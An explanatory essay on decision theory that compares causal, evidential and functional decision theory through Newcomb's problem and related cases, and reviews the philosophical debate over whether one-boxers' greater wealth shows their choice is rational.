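# What makes one decision theory better than another

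## The rival theories and the cases that divide them

Decision theory is the study of rational choice, especially when the results of an act are uncertain. Most decision theorists broadly agree that a rational chooser considers each available act, weighs how good its possible results are against how likely they are, and does whatever comes out best. Since about 1970 they have disagreed about what "how likely" should mean here. Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) are the two established positions, and functional decision theory (FDT) is a newer challenger. The theories recommend the same act in nearly all everyday choices. They differ in a small group of odd cases, many of which involve someone who can predict what the chooser will do, and much of the argument over which theory is better is about those cases.

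### Utility, credence and expected utility

A utility is a number that measures how much an agent wants an outcome. A credence is her degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by how likely it is if she performs the act. In the umbrella example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker has credence 0.6 in rain. Carrying an umbrella keeps her dry but encumbered, which is worth 5 to her whatever the weather. Without it she gets 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

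The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. If the outcomes had utilities of 4, 2 and 8 instead of 5, 0 and 10, she would still rank them the same way, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Utility also differs from money, because a thousand dollars means more to a poor person than to a millionaire, and people want things besides money. Discussions of the cases below still usually count a dollar as one unit of utility, which keeps the arithmetic easy. Correcting for the difference would move some thresholds without ending the disagreement.

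The difficulty lies in the words "how likely it is if she performs the act". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. His mistake is to ignore that the probability of passing varies with whether he studies. Studying helps cause a pass and is also evidence that he will pass. Both connections favour studying, so in this case it makes no difference which one the calculation uses. EDT and CDT disagree about which one it should use.

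### Evidence and causes

In its classic form, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed, EDT uses ordinary conditional probability. P(S | A) is the agent's credence in state S given act A: her credence that both are true, divided by her credence in A. Summing over the possible states of the world,

EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A & S)

where U(A & S) is the utility of doing A when S obtains. The agent should choose the act that would be the best news to learn she had performed.

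CDT counts only what the act would bring about. It comes in several versions, which agree about the standard cases. David Lewis's version, from 1981, divides the possibilities into hypotheses K, each of which spells out how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. Then

EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(A & K)

The weight on K is P(K) rather than P(K given A), because the agent's act has no influence over which hypothesis is true. The weight is therefore the same for every option, however much evidence about K an option might provide. She should choose the act whose effects she expects to be best.

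EDT and CDT evaluate acts with different kinds of supposition. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the difference with a historical example. If Nazi Germany did have nuclear weapons in 1944, we infer that something, perhaps sabotage, stopped Hitler from using them, since we know he never did. But if the German bomb programme had succeeded, he would probably have used the bomb. EDT uses the first kind of supposition, "given that it is so", and CDT uses the second, "if it were so".

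### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the case that made this difference famous, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already predicted her choice, and put the million in the opaque box if and only if the prediction was that she would one-box. Her choice cannot change what the box contains, and she knows all of this.

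| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | Nothing |

Start with EDT. Let p be the predictor's accuracy, meaning the agent's credence that the prediction is right given whichever act she performs. (The share of predicted one-boxers who go on to one-box is a different quantity, and it need not equal p.) The evidential expected utilities are:

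- one-boxing: p × 1,000,000
- two-boxing: (1 − p) × 1,001,000 + p × 1,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when 2,000,000p is greater than 1,001,000, or when p exceeds 0.5005. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, the expected payoff is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. At 99%, the figures are $990,000 and $11,000.

So a predictor hardly better than a coin toss is enough to create the conflict. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) gives the threshold for any pair of prizes. If r is the value of the smaller prize divided by that of the larger, the conflict begins once the agent's estimate of the average reliability exceeds (1 + r)/2. The prediction doesn't have to come before the choice, as long as the choice cannot affect it. Lewis could therefore count a version of the prisoner's dilemma as a Newcomb problem. Two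 prisoners in separate rooms are each offered a thousand dollars, and each gets a million if and only if the other turns the thousand down. If the prisoners think enough alike, each one's choice serves as a prediction of the other's. To readers who would dismiss Newcomb's problem as too far from real life, Lewis replied that prisoners' dilemmas are "deplorably common".

For CDT the predictor's accuracy drops out. Let q be the agent's credence that the opaque box is full. Since neither act affects the contents, q is the same in both sums:

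- one-boxing: q × 1,000,000
- two-boxing: q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each column of the table, so she does not need to know whether q is 0.99 or 0.01. Two-boxing causally dominates one-boxing, which means that it does better in every state of the world, where the states are matters her choice cannot influence.

Greene (2018) points out in *Success-First Decision Theories* that dominance arguments apply only where states are independent of acts, and that causal and evidential theorists mean different things by independence. Like the two-boxer, the student who talked himself out of studying found an act that did better in every column, but he went wrong because his columns depended on his act. Whether the two-boxer makes the same mistake is central to the dispute. Schmidtz and Wright, in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, redraw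 Newcomb's table with the columns "predictor is correct" and "predictor is mistaken". One-boxing then yields $1,000,000 or nothing, two-boxing yields $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither row dominates. A causal theorist will reject the new columns because, with the contents settled, the agent's own choice makes the predictor correct or mistaken. An evidential theorist objects to the original columns because the agent's choice is strong evidence of which one she is in.

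A two-boxer can still trust the predictor. Robert Stalnaker recommended the dominating act, taking both boxes, in the 1972 letter to Lewis from which CDT largely descends (printed as Stalnaker 1980). He added that once you have made this choice, it is rational to bet that you won't get the million.

### Functional decision theory

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a third way of calculating expected utility. It treats an agent's way of deciding as a function that takes in her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. Other things in the world may depend on that same function. The paper compares this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, yet it would be odd to imagine one correctly showing 7336 while the other correctly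 showed something else. A predictor with a good model of the agent is like the second calculator.

Under FDT, an agent should therefore choose as if she were settling the output of her decision function everywhere that anyone runs or predicts it. When she considers two-boxing, she imagines the function returning "two boxes" in the predictor's model as well as in her own head, and in that scenario the opaque box is probably empty. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the expected values are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same as on EDT. But EDT counts every correlation between her act and the world, whereas FDT counts only those that hold because something depends on her decision function. One-boxing is therefore not unique to EDT, as *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) also points out.

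FDT has no formula as well defined as those of the other two theories. To compare her options, the agent must ask what would follow if her decision function returned an output that it does not return, which is like asking what else would be different if 6288 + 1048 were 3159. Yudkowsky and Soares give an equation, but it assumes that she already has a map of everything that depends on the function. They concede that how to draw such a map from experience is perhaps the theory's largest open problem. In the standard cases, though, the map is usually easy to guess. Levinstein and Soares (2020), who defend FDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, add that the theory needs an account of when two algorithms are similar enough to count as the same.

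### Transparent boxes, a hitchhiker and a lesion

The transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem goes back to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who let the subject learn what the opaque box contains before deciding about the thousand. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor has put in the million if and only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing two full boxes. If the agent sees two full boxes, CDT advises taking both, for $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000. EDT agrees, because the agent can already see the million, so her choice is no longer evidence about whether it is there.

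Under FDT, the agent should still take only one box. She asks what her function should return when it receives "both full", and she considers that a different answer might have left the big box empty. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent would take both boxes if the big one were empty. If the function returns "one box", she gets $1,000,000 in 99% of cases and $1,000 in the rest, an average of $990,010. If it returns "both", she gets $1,001,000 in 1% of cases and $1,000 in the rest, an average of $11,000.

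Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the same structure. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver will take her to the city only if she agrees to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the promise but can detect lies with 99% accuracy, and the agent values her rescue at $1,000,000. Once she is safely in the city, paying brings her nothing, so CDT advises against it. EDT does too, since she already knows that she is safe and would only be learning that she was $1,000 poorer. On FDT she should pay, because the driver's decision to pick her up depended on what her decision function would return once she reached the city.

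In the smoking lesion, an imaginary case with no predictor, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. The case resembles a hypothesis, raised by the statistician R. A. Fisher and promoted by tobacco companies, that smoking and cancer go together only because a common condition causes both. In the version in Schwarz's textbook, cancer lowers the agent's utility by 10, smoking raises it by 1 whether or not she has cancer, and her credence that she will get cancer is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she doesn't. The evidential expected utility of smoking is 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and that of refraining is 0.2 × (−10) = −2, so under EDT it seems she should refrain. Under CDT she should smoke, because smoking is better by 1 whatever her condition. FDT gives the same answer as CDT, because the cancer doesn't depend on the output of anyone's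 decision function.

Defenders of EDT have a well-known reply, the tickle defence. If the lesion works by producing a desire to smoke, the agent can notice that desire (the "tickle") and so already knows what there is to know about the lesion. Smoking is then no further evidence of cancer, and EDT permits it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this reply works for the smoking case, though they note that the same reasoning can yield a version of EDT that two-boxes in Newcomb's problem. They also call the lesion problem "badly confused", because nobody in a population of EDT followers would smoke, so the correlation that is supposed to worry the agent would not exist. They keep the example for its historical importance, which is a fair reason for keeping it here, but it is less reliable than the other cases.

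| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box |
| Transparent boxes, both full | Take both boxes | Take both boxes | Take one box |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, once in the city | Don't pay | Don't pay | Pay |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Refrain (smoke, if the tickle defence works) | Smoke |

### Two questions

Very little of the disagreement is about the arithmetic. A one-boxer and a two-boxer could agree on every entry in the tables above and still choose differently, and Schwarz's textbook reports that after more than fifty years there is no consensus in sight about Newcomb's problem. Deciding what to do when faced with the boxes, the driver or the cigarette also doesn't settle what would count as a reason for preferring one theory's advice to another's. For example, followers of EDT and FDT both leave the thousand dollars behind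 in the original Newcomb problem, but they would give different explanations of why that was right.

Lewis agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that one-boxers end up richer, but they disagree about whether this bears on rationality. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis reported the one-boxers' taunt, "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", and granted that they have their millions, but he still thought it rational to take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares count the wealth of one-boxers among the best evidence that CDT is mistaken. Part of their disagreement with Lewis is about whether a decision theory should judge single acts or the algorithms that produce them.

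## The argument that one-boxers end up richer

One-boxers who treat their wealth as evidence against CDT usually start from the view that the rules of good reasoning have no authority of their own, and that people follow them to get what they want. On this view, people should drop a rule if it predictably leaves its followers worse off than those who ignore it.

### Rationality as winning

Yudkowsky gave this view its best-known statement in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, an essay he wrote before publishing his own decision theory. "Rational agents should WIN", he wrote. Winning means getting whatever the agent values, which can include other people's happiness or the state of the world a million years from now. He also wanted to find out first which agents tend to leave with the most money, and work out from that what is reasonable. Philosophers tend to start with an idea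 of the reasonable choice and then ask whether reasonable people leave with the money.

Yudkowsky used the slogan to object to ways of choosing that do worse predictably and because of the choices they lead to. He later tried "systematized winning" as a better phrase for this. Taken literally, the slogan is false, since people sometimes win on foolish lottery tickets and lose on sound bets. He applied the same test to his own favourite methods, saying he would give up Bayesian reasoning if it ever earned systematically lower rewards than some rival "in virtue of its mere decisions".

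His principle that a rational agent should "never end up envying someone else's mere choices" rests on the same thought. She may envy another person's genes if there are prizes for having them, but if she envies only the other person's choice, she could have made that choice too. He is arguing against a passage in a 1999 book by James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, in which two players of a Newcomb game talk afterwards. A psychologist has paid a million dollars into the account of anyone he expects to refuse a further thousand. Irene refused the thousand and is rich, while Rachel took it and is not. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were the refusing type. Rachel says she does, because the psychologist would then have paid her the million. But she explains that she is wishing for the options Irene had, which doesn't mean she approves of Irene's choice.

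Yudkowsky thinks Rachel cannot separate the two. The psychologist responded only to how Irene would choose, and Rachel was free to choose the same way. He advises her, "Just do the act you envy." Rachel can answer that if she refuses the thousand when her account is empty, she ends up with nothing. She envies Irene because the psychologist expected Irene to refuse. The principle therefore counts against Rachel only if a choice and the earlier expectation of it cannot be separated, which a causal theorist denies.

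Yudkowsky also suspects that two-boxing is easy to recommend when nothing is at stake. He asks the reader to imagine a daughter with a disease that is 90% fatal. The transparent box holds a serum with a 20% chance of curing her, and the opaque box may hold one with a 95% chance. A parent might search hard for an argument that taking one box is rational, just because a parent convinced by it would find the better serum. Yudkowsky says this is an odd way to use reason. The example makes two-boxing feel worse, but it adds no new premise. A causal theorist will still point out that the better serum is either in the box or not, and that taking the weaker one as well does no harm.

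### From average returns to a single choice

Arif Ahmed and Huw Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, defend a version of the argument that needs no slogan about winning. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out their steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxers get more on average than two-boxers.
2. Everyone can see that this is true.
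3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. So CDT tells anyone who faces the problem to take the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price conclude that the rational thing to do is what CDT forbids. They think that if everyone knows one way of playing does better on average, people should play that way.

The first step needs no experiment because the averages follow from the description of the case, as Wells points out in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*. The second step distinguishes two-boxers from people who are merely unlucky, since a two-boxer can work out before she chooses that she will probably end up poorer. Lewis accepted this, writing that two-boxers could not claim to be surprised because they knew what to expect. The remaining dispute is over whether a fact about averages shows what one agent should do on one occasion.

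Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* discusses this argument through a dialogue between Erica, who one-boxed on a game show and won a million dollars, and Chloe, who two-boxed and won a thousand. Chloe first says that she was unlucky, since she might have won $1,001,000. Erica replies that luck averages out over many rounds. By the weak law of large numbers, as someone repeats a choice, the probability that her average return is close to her expected return approaches 100%. Erica adds that whatever is rational to choose once is rational to choose repeatedly. A player can therefore replace an uncertain single choice with an imagined series of choices whose average return is nearly certain.

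Erica's reply refutes the appeal to bad luck, but Chloe has a better objection. The show's predictor is right 90% of the time, so in the long run a million is available to Erica nine times out of ten and to Chloe only one time out of ten. The law of large numbers predicts how much each will collect, but it has no bearing on whether they have been facing the same choice, as Erica's argument requires.

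Wells makes a different objection, that some versions of the argument assume what they are meant to prove. They rely on the premise that an option is rational if and only if it maximises expected return, which in this sense is just EDT's expected utility. Wells thinks the argument is stronger as an inference to the best explanation. People who follow EDT in Newcomb's problem end up richer than people who follow CDT. Something must explain this, and the proposed explanation is that EDT gives better advice.

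Wells tests the inference with a case called Bluecomb. The boxes are the same as before, but nobody predicts anything. Instead, a reliable observer looked at the agent yesterday and put the million in the opaque box if her eyes seemed to be blue. Now suppose that blue-eyed players happen to take one box and green-eyed players happen to take both. Month after month, the one-boxers make a million and the two-boxers a thousand. This doesn't show that one-boxing is wise, because every one-boxer gives up $1,000 and gets nothing for it. Schwarz gives a more everyday example in a 2021 blog post, also called *Why ain'cha rich?*. People who fly first class are richer on average than people who fly economy, but that is no reason to buy a first-class ticket.

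These cases show that a gap in average wealth is not enough without the right explanation for it. They don't show that Newcomb's problem is like Bluecomb. Wells argues that it is, by supposing that the predictor works from a brain scan and looks for some neural property that one-boxers tend to have. People with the property then get a million put in front of them, just as blue-eyed people do in Bluecomb. But a one-boxer can point out that a Bluecomb player knows the colour of her own eyes, so her choice tells her nothing new about the box, and EDT recommends taking both. In Newcomb's problem, the player's choice is excellent evidence of her scan result, which she doesn't know.

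### The reply that there was no million to take

Lewis answered the taunt by denying that two-boxers had turned down a fortune. When they chose, he wrote, "there were no millions to be had". Nearly all of them faced an empty opaque box, so their choice was between a thousand dollars and nothing, and they took the thousand, which was all the money available. Nearly all the one-boxers faced a full box and took $1,000,000 when they could have had $1,001,000.

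Three years earlier, Gibbard and Harper had concluded that if someone is good at predicting how people will behave, and pays well for predicted irrationality, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded". Lewis preferred "pre-rewarded", because "rewarded" might suggest that the irrational act causes the payment.

Chloe makes the reply more vivid with a variant. Suppose the predictor pays either the million or nothing into the player's bank account the day before the game, and the player cannot check her balance. She only decides whether to pick up a box with $1,000 in it. This seems to be the same problem in every way that matters, and Erica agrees. But now leaving the $1,000 behind adds nothing to the player's account. Chloe compares Erica to a man whose wealth is no sign that he invests well, because he inherited it. She concludes that we should judge how rational a chooser is by the wealth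 her choices create, not by the wealth she finds waiting for her.

Erica protests that she gave up a thousand to get the million. Chloe answers that the predictor could make all its predictions for a long run of games before the first game starts. The total on offer would then be fixed before Erica had given up a single thousand. Erica grants that her choices didn't cause the millions to be there, but she still thinks she should get the credit for them, because leaving the thousands behind was evidence that the millions were there. Their disagreement has shifted from money to what it takes for a result to count as an agent's own doing.

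Causal theorists generally concede that someone who expects to face Newcomb's problem could rationally turn herself into a one-boxer if she can do it before the prediction, because her change of character would then cause the box to be full (Weirich 2015, reviewing Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality*). They still maintain that the act of one-boxing is irrational.

### What the predictor pays for

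The word "irrational" in Gibbard and Harper's moral is open to an obvious objection, since it assumes that two-boxing is the rational choice. Yudkowsky objects more specifically that the predictor in Newcomb's problem treats people fairly, because it fills the box for anyone it expects to take one box, however they reach that decision. He contrasts it with two imaginary beings that would be unfair. One rewards people for carrying a certain gene, whatever they choose. The other pays only those who list their options in English and pick the last in alphabetical order, and pays nothing to people who make the same choice for another reason. In Newcomb's problem, even a follower of CDT who one-boxed on a whim would get the million if the predictor had foreseen it.

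This shows that the predictor has no grudge against causal decision theorists. It is a weaker objection to Lewis, whose point never depended on the predictor's motives. If one-boxing is irrational, a predictor who pays people it expects to one-box is paying for expected irrationality, whether or not anyone describes it that way. Yudkowsky is right that Lewis needs a separate argument that one-boxing is irrational.

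Yudkowsky also thinks two-boxers are wrong to explain away their loss by calling the one-boxers' full box good luck. He compares this to saying that people who refuse to jump off cliffs have an unfair advantage over people who jump, which would be silly because the advantage consists in not jumping. The comparison is less close than he needs, because jumping causes the jumper's injuries, whereas taking the thousand doesn't empty the other box. A causal theorist can therefore fault the jumper without faulting the two-boxer.

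Ahmed's answer is blunter, as Schwarz reports it. He accepts that a player would get more by taking both boxes, whatever the opaque box contains, but thinks this "looks beside the point". On his view, causal theorists have only an intuition that it matters what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, and they cling to it despite overwhelming evidence that people who ignore such questions do better. Schwarz disagrees because he thinks practical rationality is about making the best of the situation one is in.

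Two other papers try to show that the two-boxers' reply is unavailable or empty. *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* is about what it calls the "opportunity defence", the claim that the poorer two-boxers never had a chance to make more. In a Frankfurt case, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, a man does something for his own reasons while an onlooker stands ready to make him do it if he wavers. The onlooker never has to step in, yet many philosophers say that the man had no opportunity to do otherwise. According to the paper, anyone who agrees with them cannot also use the opportunity defence in Newcomb's problem. This is a problem for two-boxers who accept the usual account of Frankfurt cases, but they can avoid it by rejecting that account.

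*Two-boxing is irrational* challenges the comparison that Lewis's reply relies on. A committed two-boxer expects to get a thousand dollars, and she believes she will get a million if she takes one box. So she cannot say she is aiming for the most money she will get. Her aim can only be to get more than she would have got by one-boxing. The paper holds that such an aim, which refers to what would have happened, justifies an act only if it generates a further aim that makes no such reference.

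Suppose a businesswoman wants above all to do better than her rival would have done in her place, and she believes the rival would have made $1 million. Her plain aim is then to make more than $1 million, which gives her a reason to turn down an easy deal worth $900,000 but no reason to prefer a $3 million deal to a $2 million one. Similarly, once the two-boxer has made up her mind, she believes that the opaque box is empty and that she would have got nothing by one-boxing, so her plain aim is to get more than nothing. But she also believes that she will get $1 million if she one-boxes, so one-boxing would serve that aim too.

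A two-boxer can reject the principle and say that getting more than she otherwise would is a perfectly good aim in itself. She can also question the one-boxer's own justification. In the paper's model of good practical reasoning, an agent does something because by doing it she will "make it the case" that she gets what she wants. The one-boxer's reasoning fits this model only if one-boxing makes it the case that she has a million, and it doesn't if the phrase is understood causally.

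### Deadlock

Lewis himself thought that neither side could win the exchange. He tried to show that both sides should accept Gibbard and Harper's moral, that a good enough predictor can arrange for irrational people to end up rich, whichever theory of rationality is true. He found, to his regret, that he couldn't.

His test was to imagine the predictor changing sides. The new policy is to leave a million if and only if the player is about to do what EDT counts as irrational, whichever act that is. If neither act is irrational by EDT's standard, the predictor never leaves a million. Let *a* be the player's credence that the million is there given that she takes one box, and *b* her credence that it is there given that she takes both. Because the sure thousand is worth a thousandth of the million, EDT favours one-boxing exactly when *a* is greater than *b* + 0.001. There are three possibilities:

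- If *a* is less than *b* + 0.001, one-boxing is irrational by EDT's standard. The predictor therefore pays expected one-boxers, which puts *a* near 1 and *b* near 0. That contradicts the starting assumption.
- If *a* is greater than *b* + 0.001, two-boxing is irrational. The predictor pays expected two-boxers, so *a* is near 0 and *b* near 1, which is again a contradiction.
- If the two sides are equal, neither act is irrational and there is never a million. Both credences are then zero, and they cannot differ by 0.001.

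So the new game is impossible, because announcing a big enough payment for an act makes that act rational by EDT's standard. Some people suggested to Lewis that a follower of EDT could still play it. She would be certain that she would act rationally, infer that there was no million for her, and take both boxes. Lewis replied that someone who is already certain what she will do has stopped deliberating. EDT then no longer distinguishes rational from irrational acts for her, because it gives one-boxing no value once her credence that she will one-box is zero.

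An evidential theorist can therefore consistently deny that irrational choices are ever richly and foreseeably rewarded, while a causal theorist can continue to hold that they sometimes are. Lewis called this a "standoff", and Terence Horgan, who took the opposing side, called it a stalemate in 1985.

A natural rule for both sides to try to agree on is that we can learn about choices by comparing people's fortunes only if those people are in the same circumstances, except for what they choose and whatever their choices make a difference to. This explains why the comparison fails in Bluecomb, where eye colour differs between the groups and nobody's choice makes any difference to it. In Newcomb's problem, whether the comparison is fair depends on what "make a difference" means. If it means causing, then the contents of the box are part of the circumstances, and the comparison is unfair because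 they differ between one-boxers and two-boxers. If it is enough for a choice to be evidence of the contents, then the contents fall under the exception and the comparison is fair. The one-boxer's argument needs the second reading, but anyone who accepts that reading has already given up CDT.

Causal theorists could argue that rational people care about the difference their choices make, that making a difference means causing things, and that CDT must therefore be correct. That argument would fail in the same way, because it assumes the causal reading of "making a difference" from the start.

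Schwarz reaches a similar verdict by asking which group of people the averages should cover. Ahmed counts people as facing the same choice when they have the same information, so he groups all players of Newcomb's problem together, and one-boxers average more. Schwarz holds fixed everything relevant that is outside the player's control, including what is in the box, and then two-boxers average exactly $1,000 more. Ahmed objects that nobody can justify Schwarz's grouping without begging the question. Schwarz agrees, but says the same is true of Ahmed's. Ahmed and Price can hardly dismiss the choice of group as a side issue, since they reject a rival example by Frank Arntzenius partly on the ground that it averages over the wrong population of acts.

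Hare and Hedden (2015), in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, proposed a variant meant to break the deadlock. Houdini, a perfect predictor, fills three crates according to which one he expects the player to take. If he expects A, he puts a million dollars in A and more than that in B. If he expects B, he puts the same amount in A and B and more in C. If he expects C, he leaves all three empty. A follower of CDT sees that B is never worse than A and sometimes better, so she rules out A. Since she is now sure she won't take A, she is also sure Houdini didn't expect her to. In the two remaining cases, C is never worse than B and sometimes better, so she takes C. She gets nothing, while people who take A get a million dollars.

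Hare and Hedden think this case is worse for CDT than Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, each side has a comparison that favours its own choice. With the crates, the evidential comparison favours A by a million dollars, but the options are tied on the causal comparison, because someone who takes C was facing three empty crates and would have got nothing whichever she took.

But a tie is enough for a causal theorist. To show that she chose badly, Hare and Hedden have to show that C was a worse choice than A, and on her way of comparing them it wasn't. They can show this only by asking her to adopt the evidential comparison, as the original argument did. Wells, too, holds that his criticism of the standard argument applies to theirs. The crates might well sway someone who is undecided and gives both comparisons some weight, because C is worse than A on one and tied with it on the other.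 A convinced causal theorist gives the evidential comparison no weight, so missing the million dollars is no more embarrassing to her than it was to Lewis.

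## Equal opportunities, and cases where other theories' followers end up poorer

When two-boxers reply that there was no million for them to take, they rely on a general distinction, which Wells states, between doing well because of one's opportunities and doing well because of one's decisions. In Bluecomb, the blue-eyed players choose badly but are rich because of their opportunities, while the green-eyed players choose well but stay poor.

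Wells thinks wealth is sometimes a sign of rationality, and gives the example of a game called Coin Toss. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000, and a player can either take the box for nothing or pay $3,000 for it. Players who pay lose $2,000 a round on average, while players who don't pay gain $1,000. All players face the same odds, so the richer players must be richer because they choose better.

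Wells holds that a comparison of wealth bears on rationality only if the people compared had an equal opportunity to succeed. Their circumstances must not differ systematically, and by "circumstances" he means Lewis's hypotheses about how outcomes depend causally on what the agent does. Newcomb's problem fails this test, although an evidential theorist has little reason to accept a restriction stated in causal terms. To use the taunt against EDT, a causal theorist therefore needs a game in which the prizes depend on something like the coin and followers of EDT still end up poorer.

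### Bets on a baseball game

*No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007) describes a bettor, Mary, who must place one of two bets on each game in a long series between the Yankees and the Red Sox. She knows the Yankees win 90% of the time.

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

Betting on the Yankees every time gains 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = $0.70 a game on average, and betting on the Red Sox every time loses the same amount. Just before each bet, a perfect predictor of Mary's choices and of the games tells her whether she will win or lose. If she hears that she will win, a Yankees bet would pay $1 and a Red Sox bet $2. If she hears that she will lose, a Yankees bet would cost $2 and a Red Sox bet $1. Under EDT she should therefore back the Red Sox in both cases, so she loses an average of 70 cents a game. A follower of CDT reasons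 that neither her bet nor the announcement affects the game. She keeps her credence of 0.9 in a Yankees win, backs them every time and gains an average of 70 cents a game.

Wells, who rejects EDT, agrees with Ahmed and Price that the example fails, even though the opportunities look equal, since the Yankees win nine games in ten whoever is betting. Before the announcement, Mary expects bets on the Yankees to do better, and EDT recommends them. After the announcement, EDT recommends betting on the Red Sox, and those bets do better on average. People who back the Red Sox win twice as much as Yankees backers if they have heard that they will win, and lose half as much if they have heard that they will lose. Mary's bet looks foreseeably worse only if we combine EDT's recommendation from after the announcement with the averages from before it.

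The causal half of the example also has a problem. In a footnote, Arntzenius assumes that the follower of CDT has no credences about which bet she will place. Suppose instead that she is confident she will back the Yankees, and then hears that she will lose. She has to infer that the Red Sox will probably win, so CDT now favours betting on them. Wells calculates that backing the Yankees is best by CDT's standard only if her credence in a Yankees win is above 2/3, and it can't be that high while she expects to back them and lose. A follower of CDT who knows how she chooses therefore can't count on the 70 cents. Both she and Mary would pay a small fee beforehand, if they could, to silence the predictor.

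Arntzenius's second example is the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, in which followers of CDT and EDT find the big prize missing. People who would leave the small prize behind, whom Arntzenius calls insane, find the big one there. Followers of FDT would leave the small prize behind, so they end up richer than followers of either older theory.

In his post *Why Ain'cha Rich*, Schwarz discusses Ahmed's answer to both examples. Ahmed counts an outcome as foreseeable only if the agent can foresee it from the evidence she has when she chooses. Someone looking at an empty box can't foresee getting a million, whatever she does. Schwarz accepts that EDT never does foreseeably worse in this sense, but he points out that the test uses EDT's own formula to score theories.

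### Paying not to look at a light

Wells tries to repair the argument with a game in which EDT's followers pay to avoid free information. They already do this in a variant of Newcomb's problem that lets players look inside the opaque box before choosing. A follower of EDT knows that if she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, which is evidence that the opaque box is empty. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, she would give up as much as $799,000, the difference between $900,000 and $101,000, to choose without looking. This behaviour is strange, but she still ends up richer than a follower of CDT.

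Wells's new game starts from Coin Toss. After the coin has settled what is in the box, a reliable predictor forecasts whether the player will buy it or take it for nothing, and then sets a light. The chance that the light is on depends on the contents and the forecast:

| | Predictor expects her to buy | Predictor expects her to take it free |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque in the box | 50% | 100% |
| Invoice in the box | 0% | 50% |

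The player may look at the light before deciding about the box, or pay $2,000 to decide without looking.

Suppose Eva follows EDT and knows that she will go on following it, and suppose for simplicity that the predictor is perfect. If the light is on and she buys, the predictor must have expected her to buy, so the box holds the cheque and she is certain to gain $3,000. If she takes the box free, the chance of a cheque is only 2/3, and her expected gain is 2/3 × 6,000 − 1/3 × 4,000, or about $2,667. So she buys. If the light is off, buying has an expected loss of about $3,667 and taking the box free has a certain loss of $4,000, so she buys then too. Wells shows that she makes the same choices if the predictor is right 99% of the time.

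Before she sees the light, though, Eva thinks buying is a mistake. The coin is fair, so she would gain $1,000 on average by taking the box free and lose $2,000 by buying it. She foresees that she will buy if she looks, so she pays the $2,000 fee and then takes the box free, for an average loss of $1,000. Casey, who follows CDT, looks at the light and takes the box free whatever it shows, since buying would leave her $3,000 worse off whether the box holds the cheque or the invoice. She gains $1,000 on average. The coin gave both women the same chances, and Wells concludes that evidential decision theory should be rejected.

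A defender could say that Eva loses only because she can't bind herself in advance to taking the box for free. If she could, she would skip the fee and do as well as Casey. Wells replies that Casey can't bind herself either, so this doesn't explain why one of them does worse.

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Ahmed denies that Wells has described any single decision problem in which EDT's followers do worse despite equal opportunities. He distinguishes four problems that the example could generate and argues that EDT's followers do at least as well in each, typically with better opportunities. As Weatherson reports the objection, Eva and Casey aren't in the same position even at the first stage, because each knows which theory she will follow at the second. Weatherson thinks this objection would also rule out evidentialists' favourite comparison, between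 one-boxers and two-boxers in Newcomb's problem, because the one-boxer expects a full box and the two-boxer an empty one.

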